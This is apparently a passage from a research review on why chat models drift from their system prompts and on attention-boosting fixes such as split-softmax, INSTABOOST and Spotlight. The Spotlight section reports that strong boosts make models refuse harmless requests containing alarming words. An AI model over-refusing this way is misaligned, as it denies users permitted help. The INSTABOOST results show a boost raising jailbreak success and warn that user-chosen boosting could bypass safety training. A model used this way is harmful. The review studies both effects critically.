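Most of these curves are averages, and a smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual conversations. For example, if there were a 0.6% chance in each round that the model would suddenly stop following its instruction for good, average compliance would fall as gradually as it does in SEQUOR with one instruction.

Recovery changes the shape of the compliance curve. If chatbots slip in 5% of rounds and recover in 15%, average compliance settles at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. It would move more than four fifths of the way to that level in eight rounds, which would look like an equilibrium. If chatbots almost never slip, the curve stays flat, as it did for the newer trading agents on their own runs. If a demanding request makes many chatbots slip at once, the curve drops in a step.

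The same average could come from an instruction's influence weakening slowly in every conversation. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following individual conversations and counting how often a model slips and how often it recovers. The difference matters because a check on each reply can catch a sudden slip, whereas a slow weakening might show up only when a difficult request arrives.

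Some recent models hardly drift in particular tests. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gemma 4 31B complied almost completely at every depth, while other models became less likely to obey prohibitions. GPT-5.1 was the steadiest of the trading agents, and GPT-5.4 had the fewest lapses in Kruthof's test under both judges. Both GPT models have newer successors, which may be steadier.

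A model that follows instructions well on one task may not do so on another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's compliance declined slowly over 50 rounds of everyday questions, yet most of its research proposals violated the brief by the second round. Qwen3-235B kept its investment goal for 30 steps under pressure, but abandoned it after taking over another agent's run.

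## Does the fall in attention cause the drift?

The system prompt's share of attention falls as a conversation grows, and compliance often falls too. Li and colleagues describe their observation as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. Many other things build up over a conversation, including the model's mistakes and the user's requests, and any of them could produce the same correlation.

The attention-decay hypothesis makes three causal claims, and each needs its own test:

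1. A longer context lowers the prompt's share of attention. Recording the attention weights as the context grows can test this.
2. A lower share weakens the prompt's effect on the hidden state. To test this, researchers have to change the share while keeping the text the same, then measure the prompt offset.
3. A weaker effect on the hidden state lowers compliance. This takes an experiment that changes the effect and then scores the replies.

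The curves of π(t) support the claim about context length, at least in the few models and heads that researchers have measured. Testing the other two claims requires interventions.

### Cancelling dilution

Xiang tested whether the prompt's share controls the prompt offset by adding a term to the attention logits of the prompt tokens:

new logit = old logit + s · ln(N / P)

Here N is the number of tokens in the context so far, P is the length of the prompt and s is the strength of the boost. At s = 1, the added term grows just fast enough to cancel dilution.

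If a head gives every token the same logit, a 30-token prompt's share of attention falls to 3% after 970 more tokens. At that point, the boost multiplies the weight of each prompt token by 1,000/30, or about 33, relative to later tokens, which raises the share to 51%. At 9,970 tokens after the prompt, the share would be 0.3% without the boost and 50% with it.

Xiang applied this to Pythia-160m and measured the prompt offset as before. In the last layer measured, the decay exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25, so the model keeps 56% of the offset instead of 22% when the context grows tenfold. In the untrained version, the exponent fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so the offset almost stopped fading.

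An earlier run on three hand-written scenes compared the fading that remained after the boost with the remaining fall in attention. In the untrained model, the exponent was 0.06 to 0.08 for the offset and 0.09 for attention. After 512 training steps, it was 0.23 to 0.28 for the offset and 0.26 for attention. This close match is good evidence that attention to the prompt sets the rate of fading early in training.

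The match does not hold in the fully trained model. Xiang also fitted a separate boost to each head to stop its attention to a typical prompt token from falling. In that model, the boost made the exponent slightly negative in every layer reported, which means that the prompt's influence grew with distance. Xiang takes this as a sign that the attention a head gives the prompt differs from the information it carries.

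### The placebo and the cost

A boost this strong disturbs the model, which might flatten the curve for reasons unrelated to the prompt. As a control, Xiang gave an equal boost to text of the same length just after the prompt. The table shows the last-layer exponent for both boosts in the trained model, along with the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

| Strength s | Exponent, prompt boosted | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
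|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | unchanged | 0.65 | unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Damage to the model does not explain the result. The placebo at full strength raised perplexity by 10.3% and left the exponent at 0.53. Boosting the prompt at half strength gave a slightly better exponent, 0.48, and raised perplexity by only 2.6%.

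The placebo also conveys some of the prompt's influence indirectly, though, because the text it boosts comes right after the prompt and already carries some of its content. In layer 6, the placebo lowered the exponent from 0.56 to 0.34, about half as much as the real boost did. A placebo with no trace of the prompt would presumably have lowered it less, so the comparison is conservative.

Perplexity rose partly because the Wikipedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so attending to the prompts made prediction worse. In the run on hand-written scenes, when the model continued its own text, boosting attention to the prompt at full strength raised perplexity by 8.3%, while the placebo raised it by 10.8%. The separately fitted boosts raised it by at least 140%.

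Xiang's experiment shows that more attention to the prompt preserves its trace in the hidden state. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks, which is a slightly stronger claim than the experiment supports. A boost that grows with the context would flatten the curve whatever had caused it to fall. If a change of subject lowered the prompt's logits, for example, the boost would compensate for that too. The clearest evidence that dilution can cause fading by itself comes from untrained networks, where attention is nearly even and little else could be responsible.

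The measured outcome is also a trace in the hidden state, which is very different from compliance. The prompts were ordinary sentences, with no instructions for the model to follow.

### From attention to compliance

Xiang ran some small compliance tests using the instruction to answer only in French. Without a boost to attention on the instruction, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct wrote 31% of its 2,048-token replies entirely in French. With a boost of s = 0.5, it wrote 94% of them entirely in French. Attention to an instruction can therefore have a large causal effect on whether a small model follows it.

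The tests give less support to dilution as the cause of drift. Without a boost, 78% of eight-turn conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed in French to the end. This rose to 84% or 91%, depending on strength, with a boost that grew with the context, and to 84% or 88% with a constant boost of the same average size. If dilution caused the drift, the growing boost should do better than the constant one late in the conversation.

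This is a weak test, however. Each condition had 32 conversations, so the difference between 78% and 91% is four conversations. The two kinds of boost also hardly differed, since even at the higher strength, 0.25, a context ten times as long adds only 0.58 to the logits. Xiang concludes that extra attention helps, whatever the shape of the boost.

### Prohibitions and requirements

The largest study that attributes drift to attention relies only on behavioural evidence. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, published in April 2026, Yeran Gamage ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. Each trial is a scripted conversation in which an agent investigates why a web application keeps timing out. In the second turn, the user tells the agent to read a policy file with eight rules. Three require responses to begin with "STATUS:", end with a fixed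 tag and include an incident number. The other five prohibit bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

The user then keeps telling the agent to continue. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a script checks the reply against all eight rules. The request is the same whenever it comes, so a decline in compliance cannot be due to a harder question.

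Gamage ran the trials in three versions, or arms:

- The agent has only its three basic tools.
- The agent also gets descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, which add about 10,000 tokens.
- The agent gets 20 padding descriptions with a similar structure but no content about cloud operations.

The best-known result is a fall from 73% to 33% in compliance with a single prohibition, the ban on bullet points, while compliance with requirements held. It comes from Mistral Large 3 in the arm with only the basic tools. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% at turn 5 to 53% at turn 25, but compliance with the other three prohibitions never dropped below 87%. In Qwen 3.5, compliance declined much only for the ban on bullet points. Qwen 3.5 also often failed to meet one of the requirements, adding the closing tag to fewer than half of its summaries at every depth.

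Gamage has rule-by-rule records for only four models. For all 12, the paper reports how often the summary broke at least one rule. With only the basic tools, that rate rose between turn 5 and turn 25 in seven models, fell in three and did not change in two. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule every time, so its record shows no decline in compliance to explain.

### Why attention is a doubtful explanation

Gamage proposes attention dilution as the mechanism but acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and did not measure attention weights. The agent also read the rules from a file, so the results apply to system prompts only by analogy. A model may give text in a file less authority than a system prompt, even at the start of a conversation.

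The most direct test of dilution in the data is the comparison between the arms with and without cloud tools. Here is how often Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points, with 30 trials behind each figure:

| Turn of the summary | Basic tools only | With 20 cloud tools |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% |

The longest contexts reached about 35,000 tokens. If all tokens had equal attention logits, adding 10,000 would cut the share of attention on the rules by at least a quarter at every depth. Yet from turn 10 onwards, the extra tokens made no difference to compliance beyond what chance could produce. Compliance fell as the number of turns grew, with or without them. But the cloud tools reduced Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same rule from 60% to 10% at turn 5, when the conversation was still short.

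The padding arm also counts against pure dilution. Gamage used it with two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, whose failure rates had risen by 12.7 and 7.3 percentage points with the real tool descriptions. Padding reproduced 38% of that rise in Gemini and none of it in Llama, even though the padding descriptions were longer on average than the real ones. In the abstract of the ICML version, Gamage writes that token volume alone does not drive the effect.

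Attention could still be involved. Descriptions of cloud tools are relevant to someone debugging a server, so they may have higher attention logits than padding and take more attention from the rules. Attention to the rules would then decay for a reason other than dilution. Confirming this would require measuring the attention weights.

Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in two of its 363 trials. Gemma also uses softmax, so its attention to the rules presumably fell. Either the fall was small or the model can comply with little attention to them. Gamage also suggests that the server might reinsert the system prompt at every step, but this could hardly protect rules that came from a file.

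### A failed replication

A pre-registered replication with DeepSeek V4 Pro, also from 2026, found the reverse pattern. It tested prohibitions and requirements at increasing depths of conversation over 1,800 sessions. At a depth of 10, the model followed prohibitions 39% of the time and requirements 0%. Mistral Large 3 had followed requirements more often than prohibitions, by 67 percentage points.

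The failed replication shows that prohibitions are not always the weaker kind of instruction, though one failure on one model does not refute the effect in Mistral. DeepSeek's V4 models also use compressed and sparse attention, so a rule can lose attention in ways that the dilution formula does not describe.

The same experiments exposed a problem with the filler that researchers use to lengthen conversations. The standard filler happened to repeat wording from the rules, so longer conversations also contained more accidental reminders. With that filler, the model's replies were often too ambiguous to score, and most of the ambiguity disappeared when the filler was neutral. Any study that adds text to test the effect of length also adds content, which may affect the results more than the length does.

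### Imitation of earlier replies

A model that copies its own earlier replies would show many of the same declines. Gamage acknowledges that a violation at turn 10 could serve as an example at turn 16 and so inflate the measured decay.

If the model imitates its earlier replies, compliance can improve as the context grows, whereas dilution alone would reduce it. In the arm with basic tools, Nemotron 120B included the incident number in 37% of summaries at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25. Its use of the "STATUS:" opening rose from 57% to 100% by turn 10. Gamage treats the low early figures as evidence against imitation, arguing that imitation would have kept compliance high from the start. But if each correct reply made the next more likely, one would expect compliance to rise gradually from a low start.

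Imitation could also explain the opposite results in Mistral and DeepSeek. As a conversation continues, the model has more of its own replies to copy, whether they meet a requirement or omit it. Small early differences in compliance could therefore grow until compliance is near 100% or near 0%. The replication did not test this explanation.

The clearest evidence comes from changing the earlier replies while keeping the length fixed. When Robinette and colleagues did this, compliance at 50 rounds differed by 61 points between obedient and disobedient histories. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison in nine models over 36 turns, continuing each one either from its own earlier replies or from the correct ones. Under an over-specified prompt, the replies of models using their own history became less like the correct ones within ten turns and never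 recovered, while similarity stayed flat with the correct history. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff to another facility, but it produced the handoff once the researchers restored the correct history.

This effect depended heavily on the prompt. The two histories gave indistinguishable results under the three lightest prompts, and the average difference over all prompts was not significant. Imitation seems to matter most when a prompt is hard to follow.

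Deleting earlier replies is a less informative test. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites a finding that removing all of the assistant's earlier turns from the context sometimes doesn't reduce the quality of a conversation. Deletion removes bad examples, but it also shortens the context and so reduces dilution. When Wan and colleagues deleted most of an agent's history at regular intervals, attention to matching positions in earlier replies fell by 7% and attention to the system prompt rose, and either change could have improved the scores.

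They also reduced copying without shortening the context. For the same situation, they collected one action the model chose with a long history and one it chose with a short history, then trained the model to prefer the second. With the full history kept, the copying pattern weakened by 14.5%. The average score over eight tasks rose from 54.4 to 59.0 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 48.3 to 47.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores measure task success, so they are only indirect evidence about compliance with a system prompt.

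Attention decay may still contribute. In Robinette and colleagues' test, when the earlier replies were all obedient, including the instruction raised compliance by about 32 points at 10 rounds and about 18 at 50. The instruction's effect shrank, although so many obedient examples may have made it redundant. Attention decay and copying from earlier replies also overlap as explanations, since copying works through attention and any weight that goes to earlier replies is unavailable to the prompt. Measuring the prompt's share of attention in obedient and disobedient histories of equal length would help separate them. If the shares were equal, they could not explain the gap in compliance.

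### Competing content

Competing content is another possible cause. Even in a short context, replies and documents could lead the model to do something other than follow the instruction. Two contexts of the same length could then have very different effects, which dilution does not predict. This happened with the cloud tools and the padding, and in the experiment by Dabas and colleagues, where memories of equal length corrupted very different numbers of tool settings.

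*Prompting Against Persona Drift* draws on an argument that transformers lack executive control, the ability to focus more strongly on a task as distractions increase. On this view, an attention head doesn't raise the prompt's logits as competing text accumulates, so that text eventually outweighs the prompt. This resembles dilution, but the effect depends on how distracting the text is, which a token count measures poorly.

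Competing content could reduce compliance by taking attention from the instruction, or it could influence the output while the instruction's share of attention stays the same. In the first case, raising the prompt's share should fully restore compliance. In the second, raising it would help only by outweighing the other text, and the share might need to go well above its starting level. A researcher could distinguish these cases by restoring the original share exactly instead of adding an arbitrary boost.

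### Conflicting instructions

Drift may also come from a user asking for things that the system prompt forbids. Such drift should start with the conflicting request, however long the conversation is by then. Dongre and colleagues describe a conversation in which LLaMA-3.1-8B exceeded a word limit in the second and third turns, as the user's stylistic requests began to conflict with the original constraints. Diluted attention is unlikely to explain drift that early in a conversation.

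Kruthof tested the effect of conflict more systematically, running the same seven models with and without pressure. In some six-turn runs, the user kept asking for changes to the research proposal. In others, the user mostly said "Continue". Adherence to the constraints was 0.34 points lower under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for the total number of tokens. Dilution depends on the number of tokens, so it would not produce this difference. Blind human raters confirmed the lapses, finding an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

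The models could also restate the constraints with an average accuracy of 97% while breaking them. Kruthof argues that forgetting therefore cannot explain the lapses. This rules out forgetting only in the sense that the model can no longer read the constraints. A request to list the constraints shares words and meaning with them, which gives them high attention logits, while a request for a more novel proposal does not. The model can therefore recall the constraints almost perfectly when asked and still attend to them little while it writes the proposal. The comparison between pressure and "Continue" is better evidence for conflict.

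Conflict between the instructions and the user's messages cannot fully explain the drift. In the SEQUOR benchmark, compliance declined over 50 rounds of ordinary questions about daily life, and such questions don't countermand an instruction. If a chatbot has been told to speak French, for example, a user who asks about London in English has not told it to stop.

### Training on short dialogues

In their conclusion, Li and colleagues attribute drift "fundamentally" to a cause other than attention decay, a mismatch between how models are trained and how people use them. Developers had trained the models of that time to continue text and then to give good single replies, while users hold long conversations. These models therefore had little practice at applying an instruction from many rounds earlier.

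This account is compatible with attention decay, because a model trained on long conversations might learn to raise the attention logits of its system prompt as the context grows. But it leads to two predictions that dilution does not. Two models with the same architecture should drift at different rates if only one was trained on long conversations. And 10,000 tokens spread over 40 rounds should cause more drift than 10,000 tokens in a single message, since only the large number of rounds is unfamiliar to the model.

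The evidence is mixed on whether drift depends on the number of turns or the number of tokens. Across Gamage's trials, the number of tokens predicted failures, and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction. But many of the extra tokens came from the cloud tools, so the estimate may partly reflect the content of those tokens rather than their number. In Mistral Large 3, however, compliance followed the number of turns.

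Newer models also tend to drift less. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini abandoned its investment goal, while several newer models kept to theirs for 30 steps. Better training could explain this, but the models also differ in size and architecture. A proper test would train one model on short conversations and a copy of it on long ones, then measure each model's compliance and the share of its attention that goes to the system prompt. If the copy complied better with the same share, low attention could not have caused the first model's lower compliance.

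### Which links hold

There is good evidence that a longer context lowers the system prompt's share of attention, although the evidence comes from few models and the decline is uneven. Experimental evidence from one small model supports the claim that a lower share weakens the prompt's effect on the hidden state. Raising the share in that model preserved the effect far better than a placebo did. Nobody has repeated this in a large chat model.

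Attention decay probably contributes to drift, but the evidence does not support treating it as the main cause. Raising attention to an instruction makes small models follow it more often, but no experiment has shown that the ordinary fall in attention is large enough to make a model stop following it. In larger models, the content of the context often affects compliance more than its length, and several of the declines in compliance that researchers attribute to attention can be explained more simply by the model's own earlier replies.

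## Split-softmax and other ways to raise attention to the instruction

Raising attention to the system prompt might reduce drift even if falling attention is not its main cause. An attention boost increases this attention while the model generates text, without retraining the model or adding anything to the context. Li and colleagues proposed one such boost, split-softmax, to reduce drift. Later boosts change the same attention weights and differ mainly in how strong they are at each point in a conversation.

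### How split-softmax works

Split-softmax adjusts the attention weights after the softmax and before the head averages the values. It does this in every head of every layer, for each token the model produces:

1. Add up the weights on the system-prompt tokens to get the prompt share, π.
2. Raise π to the power k, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The result, π^k, is the new prompt share.
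3. Multiply the weight of every prompt token by π^k / π, and the weight of every other token by (1 − π^k) / (1 − π).

The weights still sum to 1, because those on the prompt tokens now total π^k and the rest total 1 − π^k. A smaller k gives a stronger boost. At k = 1 nothing changes, and at k = 0 the head would attend only to the system prompt.

With k = 0.5, a prompt share of 0.25 becomes 0.5, so each prompt token's weight doubles and every other weight shrinks by a third. A share of 0.01 becomes 0.1, so each prompt token's weight grows tenfold and the other weights shrink by about 9%.

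Adding a constant to the prompt's attention logits before the softmax would have exactly the same effect, where the constant is the logarithm of the ratio between the two multipliers. For k = 0.5, this constant is ln(1 + 1/√π), where π is the prompt's share of attention. The boost grows as the share falls, from ln 3 (about 1.1) at a share of 0.25 to ln 11 (about 2.4) at 0.01.

Split-softmax slows attention decay but does not stop it. If the instruction's share of attention falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of later tokens, the boosted share falls in proportion to 1/n^k. With k = 0.5, making the later text 100 times longer cuts the boosted share to a tenth of its previous value and the original share to a hundredth.

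Li and colleagues point out that the weights within each group keep their proportions, which limits the disruption to the model. This could be a drawback if the first token is an attention sink and counts as part of the prompt. Suppose the sink has a weight of 0.50 and the instruction's words have a combined weight of 0.01. With k = 0.5, the prompt's total rises from 0.51 to 0.71, but nearly all the gain goes to the sink, and the instruction's words get only 0.014. If the total excluded the sink, they would get 0.1. The boost that Xiang later tested excludes the first token.

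### Guidance and repetition as rivals

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with two other remedies. System-prompt repetition reinserts the prompt, with a set probability, before each user message. Classifier-free guidance changes the model's output rather than its attention weights.

For guidance, the software runs the model twice on the same conversation, once with the system prompt and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions for each candidate token w:

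log p_new(w) = log p_without(w) + α × [log p_with(w) − log p_without(w)]

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and larger values strengthen the prompt's effect. For example, suppose "Le" has a probability of 0.6 with the prompt and 0.1 without it, while "The" has 0.3 with the prompt and 0.6 without it. Ordinary prompting makes "Le" twice as likely as "The", and α = 1.5 makes it about seven times as likely.

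The comparison used LLaMA2-70B-chat and five system prompts, one from each category of the drift benchmark. Pairing each prompt with each of the others gave 20 ordered pairs for the two chatbots. Every conversation had 16 turns, or eight rounds, and the researchers asked the model the benchmark's probe questions in each round.

Almost any method can make a model more obedient if it is strong enough, so the researchers also measured how much each one hurt the model's performance on other tasks. In the fourth turn they asked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and compared the methods at strengths that lowered exam scores by similar amounts. For a given loss, split-softmax kept the model at least as compliant as either rival did. It matched repetition at smaller losses and outperformed it at larger ones, without using up any of the context.

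The round-by-round results are less favourable. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in later ones. Split-softmax did better than repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones.

Guidance fails in later rounds, plausibly because it multiplies the difference that the system prompt makes, and that difference has shrunk by then. The run without the system prompt also contains the chatbot's earlier replies. If those are in French, both runs predict French, and the difference between them partly disappears.

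Split-softmax had its advantage at the start of the conversation, when there was little decay to undo. A remedy for decay should have its biggest advantage late, when the prompt's share of attention is lowest and the boost is largest. Split-softmax may simply make the model follow its instructions more strictly at any distance. Alternatively, the chosen k may have left too much of the decay in place, whereas repetition keeps adding prompt tokens as the conversation grows. Measuring the prompt's share in the late rounds with the boost on would help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not report this measurement.

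The comparison also used only five system prompts, which is a small sample. The researchers measured the damage only in the fourth turn, and the boost keeps growing after that, so split-softmax might do more damage in the eighth round than the calibration suggests. They also did not test a boost of constant size, so it is unclear whether making the boost grow helps.

### Four rules for the size of the boost

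Three later methods also add a number to the instruction's attention logits, but they choose it differently. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) introduces INSTABOOST, which adds the same constant, B, in every head and layer. This multiplies each instruction token's attention weight by M = e^B relative to the other tokens.

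*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces Spotlight, which sets a target for the instruction's share of attention. If a head's share, π, is already at or above the target, Spotlight leaves the head unchanged. Otherwise, it adds ln(target / π) to the logits of the instruction tokens. Xiang's log-length boost adds s · ln(N / P), where N is the length of the context and P is the length of the prompt.

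The table compares the four rules at strengths that have about the same effect when the share is 1%. For the log-length boost, it assumes the head gives every token equal weight, so the share equals P / N.

| Method | Added to the prompt's logits | 25% becomes | 1% becomes | 0.01% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | ln(1 + 1/√π) | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Log-length boost, s = 0.5 | 0.5 × ln(N / P) | 40% | 9% | 1% |
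| INSTABOOST, M = 10 | ln 10 | 77% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Spotlight, target of 10% | ln(0.1 / π), if π is below 0.1 | 25% | 9% | 9% |

These figures are for a single head with unchanged queries and keys. In a real model, boosting attention in even one layer changes the hidden states, and therefore the queries and keys in the next layer.

INSTABOOST delays attention decay. With M = 10, the later text can grow ten times as long before the prompt's share of attention drops to any given level, but the share then falls as it would have without the boost. In absolute terms, INSTABOOST raises the share most when the prompt already has plenty of attention.

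If a head spreads its attention evenly and the prompt's share is small, split-softmax with exponent k adds nearly the same amount as a log-length boost with s = 1 − k. The two methods differ when a head gives the prompt little attention for a reason other than length, such as a new message that attracts attention. Split-softmax then boosts the prompt more, whereas the log-length boost depends only on the number of tokens.

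Spotlight comes closest to holding the share steady. Its formula gives a new share of target / (1 + target − π). Venkateswaran and Contractor prove that this boosted share always lies between target / (1 + target) and the target. For a target of 10%, the boosted share is between 9.1% and 10%, however little attention the head gave the instruction before.

### INSTABOOST and the theory of competing rules

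Guardieiro and colleagues justify a constant boost with a theory in which instructions compete with the rest of the context. They build on Logicbreaks, an earlier framework that treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules to a set of facts. Some rules come from the instruction, and others from the user's message and the text generated so far. Attention determines how much each rule contributes.

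Suppose that m instruction rules and c competing rules apply at some point. The boost gives each instruction rule e^B times the weight of a competing rule. To override the instruction, the competing rules then need more influence than before, by a factor of about

(m · e^B + c) / (m + c)

With a tenfold boost, the factor is 5.5 when there is one rule on each side, but only 1.09 when there are one instruction rule and 99 competing ones. If a longer conversation adds competing rules, the theory implies that a constant boost gives less and less protection.

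The theory also predicts the main side effect, which is that too strong a boost makes the model neglect the user's question, because the details of the question count as competing rules too. A small model trained on artificial logic puzzles behaved largely as predicted. As B rose, misleading text had to appear more often before it made the model lose facts or fail to apply rules. Accuracy on puzzles without misleading text fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5. The theory is closer to an analogy for instructions about style, because an instruction such as "sound sad" is much harder to express as an if-then rule.

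The main experiment covers 15 tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used held-out examples to choose the strength of INSTABOOST and Spotlight. The table gives the average success rate for each type of task.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | With INSTABOOST | With Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Emotion | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Jailbreaking | 0% | 59% | 3% |
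| Question answering | 63% | 63% | 58% |
| Toxicity | 64% | 62% | 58% |

INSTABOOST helped a good deal with emotions and somewhat with personas, but made no real difference to question answering or toxicity. On the jailbreaking tasks, success evidently means getting the model to answer requests it normally refuses, so a boost can strengthen a harmful instruction as easily as a protective one. An operator who lets users choose which text to boost could be giving them a way around the model's safety training.

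All of these tests place one instruction before one query. They show that a boost can strengthen an instruction the model has just read, but they provide no evidence about drift.

### Spotlight over five rounds

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested Spotlight on 300 five-round dialogues, each starting with five checkable instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The model's own replies stayed in the context. Over the five rounds, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without Spotlight and 9.3% with Spotlight at a target of 10%. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B improved the most, with its decline shrinking from 22.1% to 6.3%.

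In the last round, accuracy was 25.7% higher with Spotlight than without it. The smaller decline explains only part of this difference. If all these averages are relative changes, Spotlight must already have been about 13% ahead in the first round. Like split-softmax, it seems to strengthen the instruction from the start and also slow the later decline.

These two effects may be connected. A boost that improves the first few replies leaves better examples in the context, which would slow drift even if the boost did nothing in later rounds. A researcher could separate the effects by switching the boost on only after the third round.

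Spotlight also scored higher than repeating the instructions in every round. But repetition reduced the decline more, to about 5%, compared with about 20% for the same models when the instructions appeared once. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the attention boost did better early and repetition held up better later.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also compared Spotlight with a version that rescales the attention weights after the softmax, as split-softmax does. The rescaled version did worse, especially at high targets, but this doesn't show that rescaling after the softmax is itself the problem. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that multiplying weights and then normalising them is mathematically the same as adding to the logits. If both versions had given each head the same share, their results would have been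 identical. The gap must come from some other difference, perhaps in how they treat heads that are already above the target.

### A boost that grows with length

The log-length boost raised French-only replies from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It also helped the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which started at 84% and reached 94% to 100% with every boost Xiang tried. One of these was a constant boost with the same average size as the growing log-length boost, and it did just as well.

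The small eight-turn test suggests the same thing. The table shows the log-length boost at two strengths, each with a matched constant boost.

| Boost | French share, last three turns | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|---|
| Log-length, s = 0.1 | 0.90 | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 84% |
| Log-length, s = 0.25 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 0.94 | 88% |

Without a boost, the French share after the first turn was between 0.81 and 0.87. In the last three turns, the growing boost showed at most a hint of an advantage, and only at the higher strength.

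Xiang's conclusion that the shape of the boost does not matter agrees with split-softmax's strong start in the comparison by Li and colleagues, but it applies only to contexts of moderate length. A constant boost and a growing one with the same average hardly differ over a few thousand tokens. Between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens, however, a log-length boost of s = 0.5 would multiply the prompt's relative weight by a further factor of ten.

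### Lost ability and ignored questions

Any attention the instruction gains comes from other parts of the context, which may include the user's question. Li and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell as compliance rose for all three methods they compared.

Zeng and colleagues describe a related method, V-Steer, which multiplies the stored value vectors of the system prompt by 3.5 and those of a conflicting user instruction by 0.25. This changes how much each text contributes to an attention head's output but leaves the attention weights the same.

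They tried a simple version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the whole system message and the whole user message as the two texts. At the default strength, it cut the MMLU score from 66.1 to 57.6. Most of that loss came from turning down the user message, which contained the exam question. Strengthening the system message without turning down the user message lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points and raised compliance from 7% to 43% in a separate test where the user contradicted the system prompt. Also turning the user message down by a quarter raised compliance to 61% with no further loss on MMLU.

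The choice of attention heads also matters. V-Steer normally edits only the heads where the user's text influences the next token more than the system prompt does. When Zeng and colleagues edited every head instead, compliance barely improved, but the proportion of replies that collapsed into repetition rose from 0.02% to 0.29%. Split-softmax, INSTABOOST and Spotlight all act on every head.

Too much attention to the instruction can make a model fail to answer the user's question. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it how it defined art. With Spotlight's target at 0.2, the model gave a mournful definition. At 0.4, it described its sadness and never mentioned art. With INSTABOOST, the model still gave an answer about art at M = 19, near the top of the range they tested.

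The difference probably comes from heads that normally give the instruction almost no attention. If such a head gives it 0.1%, a Spotlight target of 0.4 multiplies the instruction's relative weight by 400 and raises its share to at least 29%. INSTABOOST at M = 19 would raise that share to only about 2%. Many heads serve other functions, such as tracking the previous word, and a fixed target interferes with all of them. The two strengths are therefore not equivalent, and the example mostly shows that a target of 0.4 is too high.

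Boosting attention to safety rules carries a similar risk. In one test, with Venkateswaran and Contractor's usual target of 10%, Spotlight made models refuse harmful requests 6.2% more often on average, without making them less willing to answer harmless questions overall. At higher targets, the models refused even more harmful requests but also began to refuse harmless ones that contained alarming words. *The Safety Operator* (2026) criticizes such boosts more generally for strengthening an instruction on every input, including those where the developer would want less caution.

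Boosting attention to the instruction may also cause replies to discuss it. In Xiang's single-reply test with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the second half of the reply discussed the instruction in 19% of cases without a boost and in 56% to 69% with one. The test forced every reply to a fixed length, so much of this was filler after the story had ended. In the eight-turn test, where replies could end naturally, the boost added such remarks mostly in the first reply and did not make them more common in the late turns. At the higher strength, the first reply had 12.9 words about the instruction per 1,000 with the constant boost and 8.6 with the log-length one, presumably because the constant boost is stronger at the start. Replies were also about 10% shorter.

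### Speed, memory and access

A straightforward implementation of these boosts slows the model down. Most systems compute attention with optimised programs such as FlashAttention, which are fast partly because they never write out the full table of attention weights, which a method that edits the weights needs. Zeng and colleagues measured 24.7 milliseconds per token with attention steering on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10.3 without it. V-Steer took 10.4 milliseconds because it edits the stored values once, before the reply begins.

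The methods differ widely in how much time and memory they add. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests, Spotlight increased response time by 3% to 33%. They note that it also rules out some caching techniques and so uses more memory. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, measured PASTA, an older method that steers selected attention heads, on inputs of about 4,400 tokens. PASTA nearly tripled the time per input, from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds, and added 23 GB of memory for a batch of ten. Their own method, SEKA, changes the keys of the highlighted tokens before the model computes attention, and added only 0.03 seconds per input.

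Better programming can remove most of this cost. If m(j) is the factor by which a boost multiplies the weight of token j, the boosted output of a head is

output(t) = [a(t, 1) m(1) v(1) + … + a(t, t) m(t) v(t)] / [a(t, 1) m(1) + … + a(t, t) m(t)]

Both sums are ordinary attention outputs, so the software can multiply each value vector by m(j), append m(j) as an extra entry, run the usual attention program, and divide by the extra entry at the end. *Recency Forcing* (2026), a method for generating video, uses this rearrangement and runs more than 11 times faster than a version that changes the logits directly. *CAR* (2026), a method for models that process images, makes a similar correction after an unmodified FlashAttention run and uses less than 0.01 GB of additional memory.

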